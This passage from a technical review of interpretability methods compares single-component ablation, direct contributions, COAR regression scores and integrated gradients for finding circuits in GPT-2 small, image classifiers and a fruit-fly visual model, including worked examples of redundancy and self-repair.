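g(r − η) − g(r) = −Dg(r)η − R,

where Dg(r) is the matrix of slopes at r and R is a remainder caused by curvature. An estimate that removes the head's own output but keeps the MLP layer's output fixed misses this whole change.

For example, suppose all the quantities are single numbers, with r = 3 and g(r) = r². If the head wrote 1, removing it lowers the MLP layer's output from 9 to 4, a change of −5. The slope of g at 3 is 6, so the first-order term is −6 and the remainder is 1. If the head wrote 2, the output changes by −8, the first-order term is −12 and the remainder is 4. Doubling the head's output doubles the first-order term and quadruples the remainder.

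Khemais's abstract describes the interaction as second-order when the head is ablated, but only R is second-order. The interaction also has a first-order term, which shrinks only in proportion to the head's output, so the interaction can be substantial even when that output is small. An ordinary gradient captures the first-order term when the backward pass runs through the MLP layer.

If the researcher removes the whole MLP layer along with the head, no MLP output is left to change, so the missed term is zero. The direct contributions of the head and the MLP layer then add up correctly within their layer, but their total effects still count the route through the MLP layer twice. For components in different layers, Khemais derives an exact remainder but no practical limit on its size. He found measurable interactions between layers in three of five John-and-Mary examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter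 model.

Oskin compared the sum of components' direct contributions with the effect of removing those components together. He counted each MLP neuron and each single channel of a head in his copy of GPT-2 small as a component, for a total of 46,080. For each prediction, he ranked the components by their direct contribution to the predicted token's logit, set the top ones to zero at that token position and reran the model. When he removed the top 4, the logit fell by 42 per cent of their summed contributions. The figure was 50 per cent for the top 16 and 47 per cent for the top 64.

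These sums were about twice the real effect, whereas the sum for the eleven heads in GPT-2 small was about half of it. They differ because Oskin added direct contributions, which ignore compensation, while the sum for the eleven heads adds single ablation effects, which compensation has already reduced. On Oskin's measure, the three name movers look even more extreme, since the effect of removing them is only 11 per cent of their direct contribution.

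Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different when the others are removed. Normalisation may account for part of it. He points out that removing components shrinks the stream, and the final normalisation then enlarges what is left, which raises every positive logit.

He also looked for small sets of components that can produce a prediction when every other component at that position is set to zero. His search adds the components that feed into a set's weakened members, then removes any the set doesn't need. Across 115 predictions, the median set had eight components. The eight components with the largest direct contributions reproduced the prediction 7 per cent of the time, and eight random ones never did.

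When Oskin started the search from random components, it often found a different set. The two resulting sets had an average overlap of 0.31, where 1 would mean identical sets, and a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. The search uses the known answer at every step, so it shows only that such sets exist. But if two separate sets can each produce the answer, a ranking of components by importance can't show that either set is enough.

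### Fitting scores to many removals

Another way to deal with interactions is to measure each component's effect while others are missing too. The regression in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, called COAR (component attribution via regression), does this by giving each component a score w_i so that

metric after the removal ≈ b + the sum of w_i over the components that remain,

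where b is a constant. The fit minimises the squared error over many random groups, and each input gets its own set of scores.

The paper tests COAR on three image classifiers. Single ablation needs one run per component, and COAR needs more:

| Classifier | Components | Removed at a time | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
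| Vision transformer | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

The metric was the correct label's logit minus the highest logit of any other label, and removal meant setting weights to zero. Each method's score was the correlation between its predictions and the measured metric for new random groups. COAR had the highest average correlation on all three classifiers and at every group size tested. It beat leave-one-out, two adaptations of integrated gradients (neuron conductance and internal influence), and gradient-times-parameters, which estimates single ablations by multiplying the gradient by the change in the weights.

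The test favours COAR, because the new groups resemble those it was fitted to. Leave-one-out is exact by definition for removing a single component, so COAR can't beat it there. Still, the result shows that adding up exact single effects predicts the effect of removing hundreds of components less accurately than adding up scores measured in networks with groups of components already removed.

The size of the groups also affects the scores. Suppose two components are redundant, so the metric is 0 if both are missing and 1 otherwise. If each group contains a random tenth of all components, the second component is missing about 10% of the time when the first is. COAR therefore gives each component a score of about 0.1, the average drop in the metric from removing it. With groups of half the components, the scores would be 0.5. Leave-one-out gives 0, and the Shapley value, which in effect averages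 over groups of all sizes, gives 0.5.

If each component has a score of 0.1, the fitted model predicts that removing both lowers the metric by 0.2, but the true drop is 1. A sum of separate scores can describe the average damage from removing many random groups and still be badly wrong about the one group that matters.

### From a ranking to a working circuit

After individually ablating each of the 604 connections in his model of the fruit fly's visual system, Dhawan tested how well these single effects serve to build a circuit. He kept the highest-ranked connections, set the others to zero and ran the model on eight clips of moving stripes. A clip counted as reproduced if the circuit's motion signal was within 45 degrees of the full model's and between half and twice as strong, and the network's activity stayed bounded. The circuit passed if it reproduced at least six clips.

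When he ranked the connections by their true single effects, the median number needed was 320, more than half of the network. Integrated gradients also required 320, and first-order scores required all 604. He also tried adding connections one by one, choosing the most helpful each time, but none of the ten models passed with 60 connections or fewer.

The first-order scores agreed better with exact zero ablation than integrated gradients did, yet they gave a much worse circuit. A ranking can agree well overall and still misplace the few connections that can break a circuit. If one essential connection is ranked near the bottom, the circuit fails until almost every connection is included. Hanna and colleagues had seen a single underestimated connection do similar damage in GPT-2 small.

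Even the exact ranking was a poor guide, because each connection's effect was measured with the other 603 in place, while the circuit had to work with hundreds missing. Some of the difficulty may also come from setting connections to zero, which can give cells input unlike anything they received in training.

### The case for and against single removals

The argument for single ablation is that A_j is the result of a real intervention, in which a researcher removed component j and the metric changed by A_j. A score of ½ on a global path doesn't correspond to any such intervention. If someone offers a gradient score as an estimate of the effect of removing a component, the only fair test is to remove it. Self-repair doesn't weaken this argument, since any compensation by other components is part of that effect.

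The studies critical of single ablation still use interventions as evidence. CoAx subtracts one ablation effect from another, COAR fits its scores to ablations, and both Oskin and Dhawan test their sets by zeroing everything else. Their results therefore count only against removing components one at a time.

Those objections are strong when a researcher uses A_j to decide which components matter. The name movers directly contribute 2.52 logits, but removing them loses only 0.28, so a small A_j doesn't show that a component does nothing. In the fly model, a large A_j didn't identify the connections that a working circuit needs.

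Joint ablation would reveal redundant groups, but only if the researcher knows which groups to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of eleven. CoAx avoids this search because the main heads are already known. Testing random groups doesn't solve the problem. A random group of 14 heads, about a tenth of the total, includes all three name movers about once in 1,300 draws, and includes the name movers and their eight backups about once in 26 trillion.

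Scores that divide credit among components have a mixed record. Integrated gradients gave better circuits than exact patching for Arora and colleagues, but did no better than the true effects of single components in the fly model. The two versions adapted for the image classifiers predicted the effects of removing groups of components less accurately than COAR. Edge pruning, which trains a mask over all edges together, did well on the main circuit metric without using a formula to assign credit.

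Sharing credit between components also hides redundancy, which single and joint ablations together can reveal. Two redundant components with a joint output of 1 each get ½ on a global path, and so do two independent components that each add ½. Removing one component leaves the output unchanged in the redundant pair but lowers it by ½ in the independent pair. Removing both lowers it by 1 in either case.
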